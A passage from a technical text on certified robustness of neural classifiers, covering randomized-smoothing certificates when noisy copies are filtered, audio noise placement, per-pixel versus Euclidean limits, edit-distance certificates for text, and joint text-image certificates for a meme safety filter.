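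### Certifying one network and running another

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed network, and the base network can be wrong even where the certified radius is as large as possible. Suppose a CIFAR-10 base network gives the wrong label within a distance of 0.1 of an image and the right label everywhere else. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves the image by about 14, so practically every noisy copy gets the right label and the smoothed network gets the largest possible radius, 0.95. An operator who leaves out the noise to save time gets the wrong label on the clean image.

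A subtler mismatch occurs when a system discards some of the noisy copies, for example because they are not feasible inputs or the base network is unsure about them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that one cannot simply put the vote shares among the remaining copies into the usual formula. The smoothing theorem limits how quickly the probability of a fixed event, such as "the system keeps the copy and labels it A", changes as the input moves. But A's share of the kept copies is that probability divided by the probability of keeping a copy, which also changes with the input.

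Their simplest example has one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1. The system keeps only noisy copies below −1, which it labels 0, and copies above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so label 0 gets 57.6% of the kept copies. The usual formula then gives a certified radius of 0.19, but by symmetry the decision boundary is at 0, which is 0.10 away.

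The remedy is to include the discarded copies in the total. The shares are then 18.4% and 13.6%, and the general formula gives

½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.10,

which is exact. The predictions stay the same and the network needs no extra runs.

Discarding noisy copies is safe if the kept inputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, the images with all pixel values between 0 and 1 form a convex set. Clipping the noisy copies to that range is also safe if the deployed network clips them too, because clipping discards no copies.

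Khilji and colleagues tested the released image code of AuditVotes, a defence that estimates vote shares only from the noisy copies its filter keeps. When the filter kept copies on which the network's confidence was above 0.9, this method gave 60.07% of CIFAR-10 images as correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. The sound calculation gave 32.02%, and smoothing without a filter gave 39.17%. In a separate search over 128 images, they confirmed twelve label changes inside the claimed radii.

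For some non-convex filters, bounding how widely the kept copies spread gives larger valid radii. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, this bound certified 892 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the method that counts all copies. Smoothing without a filter again certified more images, 948.

### Noise on a waveform or on its features

A certificate covers changes in the space where the system adds the noise. An audio system can add it in several spaces, because most classifiers first convert the waveform into log-mel features, which record the logarithm of the sound's energy in each frequency band over time. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared these spaces on spoken keywords and on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds.

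With σ = 0.02 on ESC-50, adding noise to the features gave 68.42% of clips a correct label and a radius above zero, compared with 65.53% for noise on the waveform. The higher figure does not make the feature version more robust, because the radii are in different units and an attacker with a loudspeaker changes the waveform. A small change to the waveform can change the features a lot, because the logarithm used to compute them is steep near silence. Adding 0.0001 to an energy of 1 changes its logarithm by 0.0001, but adding it to an energy of 0.0001 changes the logarithm by 0.69. As with prototype classifiers, extending the certificate to the raw signal requires a bound on how much the conversion to features can amplify a change.

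The units matter even when all the noise is on the waveform. At σ = 0.0025, both datasets had a median radius of 0.008. This is the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify (3.20σ), so we can learn little from it about either classifier. The radius was about 16,000 times smaller than the clip's norm for the keywords and 35,000 times smaller for ESC-50. The ESC-50 clips have larger norms because they are five times as long and Park and colleagues scaled all clips to the same average loudness.

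If the noisy input is processed before it reaches the network, the certificate applies to the processing and the network together. Clipping the noisy waveform to between −1 and 1, for example, gives a certificate that is still valid for perturbations of the waveform, but only for a classifier that clips its input. Clipping also lowered the share of keywords with a certificate from 92.25% to 80.05%.

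Park and colleagues also report that clipping and peak normalisation made the total change to the waveform 230 to 351 times as large as the noise. Their scaling explains most of the effect of clipping, because it gives the clean waveform a typical amplitude of 1, so clipping removes much of the recording. The paper's formula for peak normalisation restores the clean recording's peak, which would barely change a waveform with so little noise, so the formula does not explain the reported figure. Scaling each recording to a peak of 1 would explain it. Park and colleagues recommend that every audio certificate state where the noise is added, how the system sets the volume and what processing follows.

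### From Euclidean distance to a per-pixel limit

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean norm. If each of d values changes by at most a, the Euclidean norm can reach a√d. A Euclidean radius R therefore guarantees only a per-pixel radius of

R / √d.

The table shows how much this costs. The last column is for a limit of 8/255 per value, a common benchmark.

| Image | √d | Per-pixel guarantee from R = 1, in brightness steps | R needed for 8/255 |
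|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 28 | 9.1 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 55 | 4.6 | 1.74 |
| Photograph, 224×224 colour | 388 | 0.66 | 12.2 |

With 100,000 votes, smoothing can certify a radius of 12.2 only if σ is at least 3.2, more than three times the full pixel range.

A Lipschitz network can avoid the conversion by measuring both inputs and scores by their largest entry from the start. The general certificate from Brau and colleagues then becomes M/(2L), where M is the gap between the top two scores and L is the Lipschitz constant in that norm. The 2 is there because an input change of size ε can lower the winning score by Lε and raise the runner-up's by the same amount.

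Rotations change an image by far more than either kind of limit allows. Suppose a 224×224 photograph is white above a horizontal line and black below it. Rotating it by one degree moves the line by up to two pixels at the edges, which changes several hundred pixel values, many from black to white. The Euclidean norm of this change is more than 20, and the largest change to a single value is 1.

### Certificates for edits to text

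Text has no natural Euclidean distance, since characters are discrete and an insertion changes the length. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) therefore measures changes to text with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, carry the product bound over to this distance for convolutional text classifiers. Inside the network, the characters become vectors, so they need a distance between sequences of vectors. In theirs, inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector by another costs the distance between them. The calculation has three parts:

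1. For the layer that turns characters into vectors, the constant is the largest length of any character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
2. For a convolution, it is the sum of the norms of the kernel's matrices, one for each position in the kernel.
3. Multiplying these constants together, and then by the norm of the difference between two classes' weight vectors, gives a number G. One edit can change the gap between those classes' scores by at most G.

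The certified radius is the gap divided by G, rounded down to a whole number of edits and minimised over the rival classes. A gap of 2.6 with G = 1 certifies two edits. (If the division leaves no remainder, the last edit could produce a tie, so a strict certificate should allow one edit fewer.)

Dividing each layer's output by its Lipschitz constant during training makes the whole classifier 1-Lipschitz. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier reached a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Each certificate takes a single pass, and verification was at least 10,000 times faster than with existing methods.

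*CERT-ED* (2024) uses smoothing instead, deleting parts of the text at random and taking a vote. Suppose an attacker replaces five tokens (words or parts of words) and each token has a 90% chance of deletion. The deletions remove all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, leaving the same text as they would have left from the original. No class's share of the vote can then change by more than 41 percentage points, so a class with 95% of the votes keeps at least 54% and still wins.

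Edit distance measures changes in spelling, which may not match changes in meaning. Replacing "buy" with "purchase" takes seven character edits but hardly changes a sentence's meaning, while changing "now available" to "not available" takes one edit and reverses the meaning. A small certified radius therefore excludes most rewordings but may include edits that should change the answer.

### Changing text and image together

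Separate certificates for text and image do not cover an attacker who changes both. Suppose a safety filter flags captioned images with a smoothed score above 0.5, and one image scores 0.9. An allowed caption edit might lower the score to 0.6, and so might an allowed image change, which would take a perturbation of about 1.03σ in the worst case of the smoothing lemma. The filter would still flag the captioned image after either change alone. If the attacker makes both, the caption edit lowers the score to 0.6, and in the lemma's worst case the image change could then lower it to 0.22.

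Chaining the two results in this way gives a valid joint bound, but it may be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst case twice. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly derives a joint certificate that allows up to d changed tokens together with an image perturbation of norm up to ε.

The method adds random changes to the tokens and Gaussian noise to the image. For each noisy pair of text and image, it computes the ratio of the pair's likelihood under the attacker's input to its likelihood under the original. The worst possible base network gives a score of 1 to the pairs with the lowest ratios and 0 to the rest, with the cut-off set to match the observed average score. With text alone, many noisy texts can share the same ratio, so there may be no exact cut-off. The Gaussian noise spreads the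 ratios out continuously, so a program can find a single cut-off numerically. The program then computes this network's score under attack and takes the lowest value over all permitted token changes.

The certificate also depends on the threshold τ above which the filter flags an input. For changes to the image alone, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p is the smoothed score. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. But the deployed filter must then flag everything that scores above 0.1, which may include many harmless inputs.

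Delattre and colleagues tested the method on memes whose picture and caption are each safe alone but unsafe together. They also tried an alternative that independently keeps random parts of the text and the image and takes a vote. The alternative certified none of these memes, because the smoothed probability of "unsafe" fell below the threshold no matter how much of each input it kept.
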